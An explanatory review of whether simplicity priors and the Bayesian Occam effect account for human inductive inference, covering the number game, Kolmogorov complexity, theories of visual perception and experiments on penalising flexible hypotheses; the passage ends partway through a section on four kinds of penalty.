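# How well simplicity-based priors describe human inductive inference

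## What a simplicity prior is and what it would mean for people to have one

Inductive inference is the step from observations to a conclusion that goes beyond them, such as a rule, a cause or a prediction. Children do this when they speak new sentences after hearing a limited number of others, and engineers do it when they draw a curve through six measurements. Observations alone never settle the conclusion. To break ties, philosophers have long recommended Ockham's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis, or candidate account, that fits the observations. Psychologists later considered whether people actually have this preference, and whether it takes the form of a simplicity prior, a set of starting probabilities in which a hypothesis gets less probability the longer it takes to describe.

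Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, distinguishes the normative question of whether scientists should use the razor from the descriptive question of whether people and other organisms use something like it in perception, memory and thought. Experiments can address the descriptive question only after someone has said what "simple" means and how to measure it.

### Too many hypotheses

Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *Simplicity*, give several examples of the underlying problem, which is that infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of data. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Two English sentences fit a grammar that analyses them sensibly, a grammar that lets any word follow any other, and a grammar that generates only those two sentences. More data would rule out some grammars but still leave infinitely many.

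The number game, devised by the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum, is a laboratory version of the problem. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) describes a hidden computer program that generates numbers from 1 to 100. Participants see a few of these numbers and judge which others the program is likely to produce. They can infer very little from 60 alone. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, the number 20 seems likely and 53 does not. After 60, 52, 57 and 55, the reverse is true, even though "any number from 1 to 100" fits all three sets.

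Bayes' rule gives the standard way to compare two hypotheses, H1 and H2, in the light of data D. In odds form it reads:

P(H1 | D) / P(H2 | D) = P(H1) / P(H2) × P(D | H1) / P(D | H2)

The left side is the odds after seeing the data. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, the odds before seeing it. The second compares the likelihoods, or how probable the data would be if each hypothesis were true. A preference for simplicity can enter through either ratio, and writers use the same word for both.

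### Simplicity in the prior

Suppose each hypothesis has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its description in some chosen language. Each additional bit then halves the prior probability. A hypothesis of 10 bits has prior odds of 2^(−10) / 2^(−14) = 2^4 = 16 to 1 over a hypothesis of 14 bits. If the observations are equally probable under both, the odds stay at 16 to 1 however many observations there are. The longer hypothesis becomes the more probable one only if the data are more than 16 times as probable under it as under the shorter one.

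The halving comes from using a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where one description ends. For any such code, the numbers 2^(−L) add up to at most one, which lets them serve as probabilities. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) draws the consequence that at most 2^k predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. For example, at most 1,024 hypotheses can have descriptions of up to 10 bits, so each can have a fairly large share of the probability.

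Before the coding theory existed, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed a "simplicity postulate" in 1921 that gave simpler equations higher prior probability across an infinite list of equations. Equal probabilities on an infinite list could not add up to one, so some equations must be less probable than others. Karl Popper objected, as Sober recounts, that simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones. For example, if every straight line counts as a parabola whose squared term is zero, a curve cannot be more likely to be a straight line than a parabola. The usual reply is to compare hypotheses that exclude each other, such as straight lines and parabolas whose squared term is not zero. The laws of probability then allow either hypothesis to have the higher prior.

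### Simplicity from the likelihood

The Bayesian Occam effect can arise without a simplicity prior. In the number game, "multiples of ten" allows 10 numbers and "any number from 1 to 100" allows 100. If the program draws at random from the numbers its rule allows, a given multiple of ten has probability 1/10 under the first hypothesis and 1/100 under the second. Each multiple of ten observed therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 10. If the two hypotheses start with equal priors, the odds are 10,000 to 1 after 60, 80, 10 and 30. Psychologists call this version of the effect the size principle.

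The two mechanisms can favor different hypotheses, and the one that makes sharper predictions can overtake the one that is simpler to state. Suppose "any number" takes 10 bits to state and "multiples of ten" takes 14. The broad hypothesis then starts ahead by 16 to 1. It still leads by 1.6 to 1 after one observation, but the narrow hypothesis leads by 6.25 to 1 after two and by 625 to 1 after four.

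The same calculation can be done in bits. In Claude Shannon's information theory, an event of probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to record, so each number takes about 3.3 bits under "multiples of ten" and 6.6 bits under "any number". The totals for rule and data together are then 27.3 bits and 36.6 bits, and the difference of 9.3 bits is equivalent to the same 625 to 1. The single instruction "find the shortest description of the data" can therefore cover both mechanisms, which also makes them easy to confuse.

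Hypotheses with adjustable parameters are a slightly different case. *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People* (Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols, 2018) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 4 times in 10 tosses. If the coin is fair, that result has probability .21. A more flexible hypothesis puts the chance of heads at n/10, where n is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. When n is 4, the result has probability .25, which is higher than for the fair coin. But most other values of n fit badly, and the average over all eight is only .11. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the fair coin ends up nearly twice as probable as the flexible hypothesis.

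Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, show that the penalty has an exact form:

log evidence = log fit − flexibility

Here the evidence is the average probability of the data over all settings, the fit is the probability of the data at the fitted setting, and flexibility is the logarithm of the factor by which the data raised the probability of that setting. In the coin example, the data raise the probability of n = 4 from .125 to about .276, a factor of 2.2. Dividing the fit of .25 by 2.2 gives the same evidence as before, .11.

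Blanchard and colleagues argue that the size principle is not a penalty for flexibility, because a more general hypothesis need not have more free parameters. When numbers are drawn from the multiples of ten, each draw lowers the odds of "any number from 1 to 100" against "multiples of ten" by another factor of 10. The penalty on the adjustable coin hypothesis, by contrast, is limited. If the coin has eight equally likely settings, the average probability the hypothesis gives to the data is always at least one eighth of the probability under its best setting. By varying the number of observations, an experimenter can in principle distinguish a fixed preference in the prior from a penalty that keeps growing.

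It is doubtful that people apply the size principle at full strength. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, removed it from a Bayesian model of the number game, so that the likelihood depended only on whether a hypothesis fitted the examples. The model's average divergence from human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) used AI agents to propose and test psychological models. One model that improved on the standard ones treated each example as weaker evidence than an ideal Bayesian would. Lake and colleagues found that fitting a separate prior probability for each of 5,084 hypotheses barely raised the correlation with human answers, from 0.66 to 0.67, but fitting the likelihoods as well raised it to 0.78. The three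 results agree, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three because they all use the same dataset, collected by Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi.

A Bayesian model can fit people's judgments well without providing any evidence for a simplicity prior. For example, the standard model of the number game uses a prior that divides probability between mathematical rules and intervals, and favours intervals of medium size. This prior is reasonable, but nobody derived it from description lengths.

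### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

The lengths of 10 and 14 bits above were assumed. The most ambitious attempt to derive such lengths is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2018) explains that a string of a billion 1s and the first million digits of π both have low complexity because short programs can print them. A typical record of coin tosses, however, can't be produced by any program shorter than the record itself.

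Ray Solomonoff built a prior on this idea in the 1960s. Feed random bits, each decided by a fair coin, into a universal machine, meaning a machine that can run any program. Roughly speaking, the prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes it as a sum over all the minimal programs p whose output begins with x:

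λ(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

Short programs contribute most to a string's prior probability, which is also higher when more programs produce the string. To predict the next symbol after a string x, one compares the prior of x followed by 0 with the prior of x followed by 1. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, because no procedure can decide in general whether a program will ever finish.

Program length obviously depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

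|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses a translator. Attaching a Java program to a translator written in C++ produces a C++ program with the same output. The shortest C++ program for x is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the translator, and the same holds with the languages swapped. The translators do not depend on x, so the same constant bounds the difference for every object.

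The theorem is very reassuring for long strings but not for psychology, because c can reverse or greatly increase the odds between two short hypotheses. Suppose c is 20 bits. That is a low figure, since *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree only to within hundreds of bits. In the first language the two hypotheses take 10 and 14 bits, so the shorter is favored by 16 to 1. The theorem allows a second language in which the first hypothesis takes 30 bits and the second still takes 14, which favors the second by 2^16, or 65,536, to 1. It also allows a language in which the first still takes 10 bits and the second takes 34, which favors the first by 2^24, or nearly 17 million, to 1.

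Enough data could overcome such differences, but experiments are small. A difference of 20 bits is a factor of just over a million, so if each observation contributes a factor of 10, it takes seven observations to outweigh it. The example sets in the number game data contain at most four numbers. The theory therefore makes no prediction about such an experiment until a researcher fixes the hypothesis language, meaning the basic concepts and the rules for combining them.

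Neth makes the same point with a string of zeros. On a "natural" machine, the shortest program prints zeros forever, so the next symbol should be 0. On a "gruesome" machine, whose basic operations differ, a program that prints some zeros and then ones is shorter, so the next symbol may well be 1. Exact Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, but Neth shows that computable approximations to them do not always do so, and a brain could run only approximations. The same problem arises in ordinary mathematics. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an equation that is simple in one coordinate system may be complicated in another. For example, a circle of radius 1 around the origin is "r = 1" in polar coordinates but "x² + y² = 1" in Cartesian coordinates.

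Researchers on human judgments of randomness ran into this difficulty early. Their sequences usually have between 5 and 50 items, and Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithmic Complexity for Short Binary Strings Applied to Psychology*, report that ordinary compression programs assign more than 40 bits to strings of one or two symbols. They conclude that Kolmogorov complexity by itself is "of no use in the situations encountered by psychologists". They instead took every Turing machine (an idealised computer) with five states and two symbols, some 26 trillion machines, and worked out how often each string is produced. Strings produced less often count as more complex. On this measure 010101010101 scores 27.0 bits and 100101110001 scores 36.1, which means the machines produce the first roughly 540 times as often as the second. The measure is definite enough to test because Gauvrit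 and colleagues chose a particular set of machines. They offer it as an objective yardstick and do not claim that people perceive complexity in the same way.

### Every predictor has some simplicity bias

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that every predictor has a simplicity bias of some kind. Given any probability distribution p, one can construct a code in which x takes about log2(1/p(x)) bits. If a predictor's own probabilities define the code, the sequences to which it assigns high probability have short descriptions. This holds even for a gambler who is sure that black is due after a run of red, because there is a language in which the sequences the gambler expects have short descriptions.

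Sterkenburg criticises the hope that Solomonoff's prior could justify Ockham's razor or guide machine learning. He argues that the prior is reliable in the long run because it gives some weight to every computable alternative, and that the proof makes no further use of shortness. The argument about codes also applies to people. Without a measure of simplicity, the claim that people prefer simplicity excludes no pattern of behaviour, so no experiment can confirm it. An experiment could, however, refute the more specific claim that people learn a category faster when its rule is short in the language of "and", "or" and "not".

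### Simplicity as a unifying principle

Chater and Vitányi made the best-known case that a single preference for simplicity underlies all of cognition. They trace the idea to the physicist Ernst Mach, who held that the mind does, and should, prefer patterns that provide short descriptions of the data. In their view, a principle for choosing among patterns must both solve the problem of induction and explain the findings of cognitive science.

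On the first criterion, they cite two mathematical results and a practical one. The first is that, under fairly general conditions, the shortest code for the data is also the most probable hypothesis, given the "universal" prior. The second is that predictions from the shortest code converge, with high probability, on largely correct ones. The practical result is that statisticians and computer scientists routinely use simplicity successfully. The universal prior already favours short programs, so the first result is weaker support than it seems. The second concerns the long run, where differences between languages matter least.

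A wide range of psychological evidence bears on the second criterion. People detect items with simple descriptions more easily in noise. The more structure they can find in a stimulus, the more easily they process and remember it, and the less random they think it is. Code length predicts how fast they learn logical categories. Chater and Vitányi also cite models of early vision, grammar learning, similarity and scientific inference that start from compression. As counterevidence, they mention that the brain also uses highly redundant codes for what it perceives. In perception, the main rival theory is that people choose the most probable interpretation, which is mathematically so close to the simplicity principle that much of the evidence fits both.

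Chater and Vitányi concede two difficulties. The first, which they call the representation problem, is again the choice of language. With limited data, predictions depend on how the mind represents the stimuli, and cognitive scientists disagree about that. The second, the search problem, is that people may prefer the simplest interpretation they can find but still fail to find the simplest one there is. They grant that the principle yields no precise predictions without a full model of both representation and search. If participants choose a complex hypothesis, a defender of the principle can therefore say that it was simple in their mental language, or that they never thought of the simpler one.

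Endress (2022), in *In defense of epicycles*, concludes from work on perception, learning and reasoning that formal complexity is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn, and that people prefer simpler hypotheses only when these are also easier to process. He wants complexity measures built from the operations that learners actually have. He roughly agrees with Chater and Vitányi that the representation must be specified, but they disagree about whether description length still explains anything once it is.

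### Three questions for any experiment

Researchers can measure a hypothesis's simplicity by counting the symbols in its formula, its free parameters, the causes it proposes or the outcomes it permits. These measures can rank the same hypotheses differently, so the first question about an experiment is which one the researchers used. Sober gives the example of chimpanzees that hide their behaviour from a human competitor. The hypothesis that they read minds looks simple because it covers many experiments at once. The alternative is a set of separate rules about behaviour, each of which is simpler than mind reading.

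It also matters whether the researchers fixed the measure of simplicity before they saw the data. Bazigaran and Sohn let the balance between rules and intervals vary and found that a weight of 0.9 on rules fit human answers best, reducing the divergence from 0.36 to 0.30. This is a legitimate way to estimate what people's prior might be, but it is weaker evidence that they have such a prior than a successful prediction would have been. A theory that lets its measure of simplicity vary is itself a flexible hypothesis, so the Bayesian Occam effect applies to it too.

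Finally, the claim that people have a simplicity prior could be about their answers or about the process that produces them. Bayesian models usually describe a problem and its ideal solution. A good match shows that people answer as if they weighed priors and likelihoods, but not that they carry out the calculation. In two experiments by Blanchard and colleagues, participants disfavored flexible hypotheses much as Bayes' rule prescribes, yet when asked to justify their choices, only 6% in the first experiment and 11% in the second mentioned anything to do with flexibility. People often can't accurately report how they reason, so they may have done the calculation unconsciously, but their answers alone can't establish that.

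## Perception: the simplest interpretation and the most likely one

Seeing is a form of inductive inference. The image in the eye is flat, and many arrangements of objects could have produced it, but people normally see only one of them. Van der Helm, in *Simplicity in perceptual organization*, says this takes 100 to 300 milliseconds. For about a century psychologists have disagreed over whether the visual system settles on the simplest arrangement that fits the image or on the one that most probably caused it.

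### Good form and probable causes

The case for simplicity began in the early twentieth century with the Gestalt psychologists Max Wertheimer, Wolfgang Köhler and Kurt Koffka. Their law of Prägnanz, or good form, holds that when geometry permits several organisations of an image, people see the one with "the best, the most stable shape". They modelled the law on physics, where systems tend to settle into states of minimum energy. It covered symmetry, regularity and harmony, but they gave no way to measure how good a form is.

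In 1953, Julian Hochberg and Edward McAlister proposed measuring the simplicity of an interpretation of a pattern by counting the different items needed to reproduce it. They predicted that people would tend to see whichever interpretation needed the fewest. Their test used line drawings that people could see either as flat patterns or as wire cubes. The cube is equally simple in all the drawings, but the flat pattern is simpler in some, such as the one where the lines form a symmetrical hexagon with spokes. As predicted, people saw the drawings as flat more often when the flat pattern was simpler.

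The rival view comes from Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, who held that we see whatever most probably caused the image. Psychologists call this the likelihood principle. The name is confusing, because the principle concerns the probability of an interpretation given the image, P(H | D), not the likelihood P(D | H) in Bayes' rule. The principle has evolutionary appeal, since animals need to see what is really there. But Feldman points out that it doesn't specify how the visual system works out which interpretation is more probable.

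### How far a drawn box slants

Attneave and Frost, in *The determination of perceived tridimensional orientation by minimum criteria*, derived a more exact prediction from simplicity. When three lines meet at the corner of a drawn box, infinitely many solid objects could have produced them. The simplest has right angles at the corner, and this assumption fixes how far each edge slants out of the page. If α and β are the angles on the page on either side of an edge, its slant φ is given by

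sin φ = √(cot α × cot β)

With angles of 100 and 110 degrees, for example, the slant is about 15 degrees.

Four psychology students used one eye to look at drawings of nine boxes. They turned a real stick, seen with both eyes, until it seemed to continue an edge of the box in depth. Each box came in three versions. In the first, all lines had the same length on the page, so anyone who saw right angles had to see edges of unequal length. In the second, the slant that made the angles equal also made the lengths equal, as in a cube. The third added perspective, so the directions of the parallel edges also fit this interpretation.

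The judged slants followed the calculated ones closely, with correlations of .97, .98 and .99 in the averaged data, but were consistently too small. For an edge with a calculated slant of 40 degrees, the fitted lines give judgments of about 19, 23 and 25 degrees in the three versions. Attneave and Frost expected some flattening in the first two versions, where some regularities favour a flat figure. They suspected that in the third, the visual system still had some evidence that the drawing was flat, perhaps because one-eyed viewing lacks the usual differences between the two eyes' images.

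The result is good evidence for a preference for regular solids, because geometry fixed the predictions and no one could adjust them to fit the answers. It is much weaker evidence against Helmholtz, because the students had presumably spent their lives among rectangular rooms, tables and boxes, so right angles were also likely. Attneave and Frost objected that a theory based on learned cues would need an enormous table linking combinations of angles to slants, and a different table for each kind of shape. But a learned expectation of right angles would need no table, since the same geometry would supply the slants.

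### Coding a partly hidden shape

Structural information theory, which Emanuel Leeuwenberg began to develop in the 1960s, is the most detailed attempt to measure the simplicity of a visual interpretation. It represents a pattern as a series of symbols and shortens the series with rules for repetition, symmetry and alternation. The series "aaa" becomes 3 × (a), and "abcba" becomes a symmetry with a and b on the outside and c in the middle. The theory then counts the parameters left in the code, using the rules in *Serial pattern complexity* (van der Helm, van Lier and Leeuwenberg, 1992). The code for "aaa" has one parameter, and the code for "abcba" has three. Operations such as "repeat" and "reflect" don't add to the count.

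To code a shape, one goes around its outline and writes a symbol for each line and angle, using the same symbol for equal elements. A square gives "papapapa", which shortens to 4 × (pa). Its load is 3, one each for the line p, the angle a and the group "pa". A regular hexagon is 6 × (pa), so it also has a load of 3. Load differs from length in bits, because larger numbers usually take more bits to write.

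When one shape partly hides another, people mentally complete the hidden shape, but not always in the simplest way. Van Lier, van der Helm and Leeuwenberg (1994), in *Integrating global and local aspects of visual occlusion*, analyze a drawing with two readings. Reading A consists of a square and another fairly regular shape, while the shapes in reading B are less regular. If people chose the simplest shapes, they would see A, but in an earlier drawing task by Frans Boselie and Dirk Wouterlood, none of the participants preferred A and most preferred B.

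Van Lier and colleagues explain this by adding two terms to the load of the shapes. The first covers coincidences in position. Two sticks dropped on a table will rarely land with their ends touching. Describing that pattern as a single hook takes three parameters: a line, an angle and another line. Describing two sticks in no special position takes five, because the description must also include a distance and a second angle. The difference of two is added to the load when the hook is seen as two separate sticks. The second term covers hidden lines and angles that the viewer has to invent. Continuing a visible line behind the front shape adds nothing.

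| Cost | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 10 | 13 |
| Coincidences in position | 8 | 0 |
| Invented elements | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 14 |

Reading A has the higher total load because the outlines of its two shapes meet in an unlikely way at four points, each of which adds two parameters. Van Lier and colleagues applied the same sum to 144 published patterns from three studies, and it correctly predicted the preferred reading for 95% of them. Choosing the reading with the simplest shapes predicted 52%, the fewest coincidences 65%, and the fewest invented elements 49%. The strength of the preference also correlated with the difference in load, at .76.

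### Do local cues beat the simplest whole?

Boselie had instead proposed, based on patterns like these, that people complete a hidden outline in whatever way is simplest near the points where it disappears, and consider the whole shape only when the local cues are ambiguous. The best-known local cue is good continuation, the tendency to see a line as carrying on in its present direction. It can't be the only factor, because most people see one of Van Lier and colleagues' patterns as a cross fitted against a rectangle, although good continuation favours one shape passing behind the other.

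The 95% therefore shows that one sum can reconcile local and global influences. It is less convincing as a test of the simplicity principle, because van Lier and colleagues devised the extra costs after other researchers had published many of the patterns as counterexamples. In their favour, they added the three costs without fitting any weights, and they checked the sum on many more patterns than the one that illustrates it. But a theory that counted only shapes would have failed on nearly half of this collection, and the simplicity principle on its own does not require the other two costs.

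The remaining errors raise the same problem. The original study assumed that people strongly prefer to see one pattern as two shapes side by side, although its two readings have equal totals. Van Lier and colleagues suggest that viewers may instead see a rectangle with a zigzag line across it, a reading that was not among the candidates. For another error, they suggest that regular hidden parts should add less to the total. Either suggestion may be right, but both were proposed to explain known errors and need testing on new patterns. In 2019, Baingio Pinna and Livio Conti reported that contrast polarity, whether a shape is lighter or darker than its surroundings, affects how people complete it, and they argued that neither simplicity nor likelihood accounts for this. Van der Helm (2020), in *Dubious Claims about Simplicity and Likelihood*, accepted the phenomena but disputed what they implied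 for the two principles.

### Chater's argument that the principles coincide

Nick Chater argued in 1996 that simplicity and likelihood had never been in competition. Helmholtz's principle selects the interpretation H with the highest probability given the image D. The image is the same for every candidate, so by Bayes' rule this is the interpretation with the highest value of P(H) × P(D | H). The largest product has the smallest negative logarithm, so the same interpretation minimises

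log2(1/P(H)) + log2(1/P(D | H))

By Shannon's formula, the first term is the number of bits needed to state the interpretation in a code matched to these probabilities. The second is the number needed to state the image for someone who already knows the interpretation. The most probable interpretation therefore gives the shortest total description.

Conversely, any code can be turned into probabilities that make the shortest description the most probable. Either principle can explain any result that the other explains, provided that the code and the probabilities match.

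Probabilities derived from code lengths need not match real frequencies. Suppose we treat the loads of structural information theory as lengths in bits. A square has three parameters, and an irregular four-sided figure with four different lines and four different angles has eight, so the square gets 2^5 = 32 times the probability of that figure. This calculation uses no data on how often squares occur, and the ratio would be badly wrong among pebbles or leaves. Chater used Kolmogorov complexity to avoid depending on a particular code, but the invariance theorem only guarantees that complexities measured in different universal languages agree to within a constant, which could easily exceed the five bits in this example.

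### Van der Helm's objection

Van der Helm accepts that both principles can be written in Bayesian form, but he objects that Bayes' rule does not determine where the probabilities come from. Helmholtz's principle requires probabilities based on how often things occur in the world, whereas the simplicity principle derives them from the structure of individual things. A model that uses structure-based probabilities is not a version of Helmholtz's theory just because it is Bayesian. Since the real frequencies are largely unknown, van der Helm thinks the two principles cannot be proved equivalent. In *On Bayesian Simplicity in Human Visual Perceptual Organization* (2017), he called the idea that an event's improbability in bits measures its complexity "wishful thinking at best".

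He raises a related point about the Bayesian Occam effect, which Wagemans, Feldman and colleagues (2012) present as a link between the two principles. The effect favours squares over rectangles if the two categories start with equal probability, because the probability for squares is divided among fewer possible variants. But the advantage disappears if each category's starting probability is proportional to its number of variants. Equal probabilities are a natural assumption for someone who believes in simplicity, while a follower of Helmholtz would have to check how common squares are. Piasini and Liu (2025) used patterns of dots to test whether people actually penalise flexible shapes.

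How much the difference matters depends on the world. A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity implies, roughly, that the complexity of the real distribution limits the gap in bits between real and simplicity-based probabilities. Van der Helm infers that the two principles probably have very different priors, because the world contains many kinds of objects, but that their likelihoods are probably close, because a given scene offers only a few kinds of view. For example, a curved edge looks straight from very few viewpoints. Interpreting a straight line as a curved edge is therefore improbable, and it is also complex because the viewpoint has to be specified.

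His example of two line segments shows how the two parts combine. The segments can be unrelated, form a T, form a hook, or lie end to end in a straight line. For each pattern, the table gives the complexity of the objects plus the complexity of their position.

| Pattern | Seen as one object | Seen as two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated lines | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| T-junction | 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
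| Hook | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Straight line | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

In a 2007 experiment with twelve configurations, Feldman found that people see the T as two objects and the hook as one, which agrees with the totals. Both parts of the total are needed, because the objects alone would favour two segments for the hook and the positions alone would favour one object for the T. The prediction is fairly sensitive to how coincidences are counted. If each counted as two parameters instead of one, the two interpretations of the T would tie.

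Van der Helm argues that even if simplicity gives poor priors, people can see well enough to catch a ball because they move. Each new view updates the probabilities, so the likelihoods soon outweigh the original prior, provided that the views are fairly independent. He also predicts that a visual system guided by simplicity would be more accurate in cities than in jungles, where shapes are more varied. This prediction could be tested, but the only evidence he offers is that jungle inhabitants rely on smell and sound.

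### Contours, grouping and symmetry

Later experiments measured some of the Gestalt preferences precisely enough to put them into Bayesian models. Michael Kubovy and others, in work reviewed by Wagemans and colleagues, showed people arrays of dots that could be grouped into rows in several directions, and varied the distances between the dots. The tendency to group dots together fell exponentially with distance. A probabilistic model can account for this by treating the dots as scattered around a few centres, with more dots near each centre. The effect is harder to explain by counting parameters, because a gap takes one parameter whether it is wide or narrow.

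The models assume that a contour usually continues nearly straight and that sharper turns are less probable. Wagemans and colleagues admit that this seems to "smuggle in" the Gestalt rule of good continuation. Measurements of the outlines of real objects, by Wilson Geisler and colleagues and later by James Elder and Richard Goldberg, give the assumption independent support. They also weaken van der Helm's claim that the relevant frequencies may be unknowable, at least for small pieces of contour. But a straight continuation is also simple, so the preference for it is consistent with both principles.

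Symmetry is the most successful case for structural information theory. To predict how easily people notice a regularity, the theory divides the number of matching relations by the number of elements. A symmetrical pattern of 20 dots has ten matching pairs, which gives 10/20, or 0.5. A pattern of ten dots and an exact copy of them has one repetition, which gives 1/20, or 0.05. People do detect mirror symmetry much more easily than repetition, and Wagemans and colleagues report that the formula also accounts fairly well for patterns with added noise. This measure is separate from the load that selects an interpretation. Van der Helm says that code length is meant mainly for comparing interpretations of one image and is not always suitable for comparing different images.

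### Light from above and slow motion

Some visual preferences seem to reflect knowledge about the world. A grey disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, and the same disc upside down looks like a dent. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below produce the same shading, so the shading alone doesn't determine which one it is. People see the disc as if light came from above, which it usually does.

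The preference for light from above is hard to derive from simplicity. "Lit from above" and "lit from below" differ by one word, and neither seems to need a longer description than the other. Simplicity might explain why viewers would assume a single light for a whole scene, but not where they would put it. A code with a shorter codeword for "above" would, by Chater's argument, reproduce the preference perfectly. But the reason for choosing that codeword would be that light usually comes from above, which is Helmholtz's explanation.

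Motion is a more favourable case for simplicity. Moving patterns look slower at low contrast than at high contrast. Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained this in 2002 with a prior that favours slow speeds. When contrast is low, the image is compatible with a wider range of speeds, so the prior has more influence and lowers the perceived speed. Simplicity can partly explain this prior without data about the environment, because an object at rest needs no speed parameter. Among moving objects, counting parameters does not favour slow speeds over fast ones, but counting the binary digits needed to write the speed does. Each doubling of speed then adds about one bit, so a speed of 8 units has about an eighth of the prior probability of a speed of 1. This would be a prediction if someone had chosen the code before measuring people's judgments.

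Since the two principles largely agree about likelihoods, van der Helm recommends that tests concentrate on the priors. One way is to change how often something occurs without changing its description. Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst did this for lighting in 2004. They let people touch the shaded shapes they were looking at, and made the shapes feel as they would if the light came from a different direction than people had assumed. Afterwards, people's judgments by sight alone shifted towards the new direction, although it was no simpler to describe than the old one.

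## Measuring how strongly people penalise flexible hypotheses

If people judge a flexible hypothesis by its average fit over all its possible settings, Bayes' rule determines how much they should penalise it. The Bayesian Occam effect therefore predicts the size of the penalty as well as its direction, but most experiments have tested only the direction.

### Spotted frogs and bags of sweets

Blanchard and colleagues asked 178 people to imagine a planet with two equally common frog-like species, velmos and zorgits. Half of all velmos have no red spots, a quarter have one and a quarter have two, and the young inherit their mother's number. A mother and her two babies each have two spots, which has a probability of .25 if they are velmos. Some participants read that zorgits always have two spots, others that they have anywhere from 1 to 4, and others from 1 to 100, with every number equally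 likely. If the family are zorgits, the probability is therefore 1, .25 or .01, respectively.

Participants compared the two hypotheses on a scale from 1 (strongly favouring velmos) to 6 (strongly favouring zorgits). As the range of zorgit spots widened, the mean rating fell from 4.62 to 3.95 and then to 2.55. The second drop is more interesting because going from 4 possible values to 100 adds no parameters. Some standard statistical criteria penalise only the number of parameters, so they would predict no drop there.

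A second scenario, with 180 participants, tested whether people judge a hypothesis only by the setting that best fits the data. Children draw 99 bags of M&Ms and 99 bags of Skittles from one of two pumpkins. Mrs Miller's pumpkin always holds 160 bags of M&Ms and 140 of Skittles. In the most variable version, a computer picks each of Mr Miller's two numbers at random from 1 to 100. If it picked 99 twice, the children were certain to draw what they did, whereas the probability is only .026 with Mrs Miller's pumpkin. But the computer rarely picks two such high numbers, so the overall odds are 104 to 1 in favour of Mrs Miller. Participants also favoured her, with a mean of 2.51.

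The ratings are a poor measure of the penalty's size, because the mean rating was almost the same at odds of 25 to 1 in the frog story and 104 to 1 in the sweets story. When the odds were exactly even, in the version with 1 to 4 spots, participants leaned slightly towards the zorgits.

Drawing tasks allow a closer comparison with theory. In *Bayesian Occam's Razor for structure selection in human motor learning*, Genewein and Braun trained people on two sources of curves, one producing mostly smooth curves and the other mostly wiggly ones. Participants then drew a curve through noisy points that either source could have produced. When both sources fitted the points equally well, participants strongly preferred the smooth one, which spreads its probability over fewer curves. *Occam's Razor in sensorimotor learning* (2014), a fuller account of the task, reports that the choices agreed quantitatively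 with Bayes' rule. Two control experiments showed that neither the extra effort of drawing wiggles nor a liking for smooth curves could fully explain the preference. But the comparison involved only one kind of flexibility, so it could not show whether people weigh different kinds correctly.

### Ten dots and two shapes

Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, designed a task that separates four kinds of flexibility. Participants see two shapes, one above the other, and ten red dots. The computer picks one of the shapes at random, picks a position on it, and scatters the dots around that position. Participants must decide which shape the computer picked. The instructions described the dots as seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds.

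The simplest pair is a point and a line. Suppose the point is at (0, 0), the line runs from (−½, 1) to (½, 1), and dots scatter around their source with a standard deviation of 1. A single dot at (0, ½) is equally far from both shapes. Its probability density is proportional to exp(−distance²/2), which is 0.88 for both the point and the middle of the line. But the source could be anywhere on the line, and the more distant ends give only 0.78. The average over the whole line is 0.85, so the likelihood ratio is 1.04 to 1 in favour of the point.

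Ten dots locate their source more precisely, so the positions on the line that fit poorly count more heavily against it. If the average position of the ten is (0, ½), the ends of the line fit only 29% as well as the middle, and the point is favoured by 1.42 to 1. An ideal observer would start to prefer the line when the average reached a height of about 0.535, while someone who considered only distance would switch at 0.5. Piasini and colleagues calculated that this small difference would give the ideal observer only about five more correct answers in 500 trials. They wanted this advantage to be small so that participants could not learn the penalty from their scores.

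### Four penalties

The theory behind the four kinds of flexibility comes from Balasubramanian (1997), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*. Rougier and Priebe's formula subtracts a single flexibility term from the log fit. Balasubramanian's approximation breaks that term into parts, and Piasini and colleagues added one more. For these shapes it reads:

log evidence ≈ log fit − (d/2) ln(N/2π) − ln V − ½ ln(h/g) − boundary term

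The first penalty, dimensionality, depends on the number of free parameters, d, and the number of observations, N. For a point, d is 0, and for a line it is 1. Volume, V, measures how many distinguishable possibilities the hypothesis contains. Here it is the length of the line in units of the scatter, so a line of length 3 is penalised more than a line of length 1.

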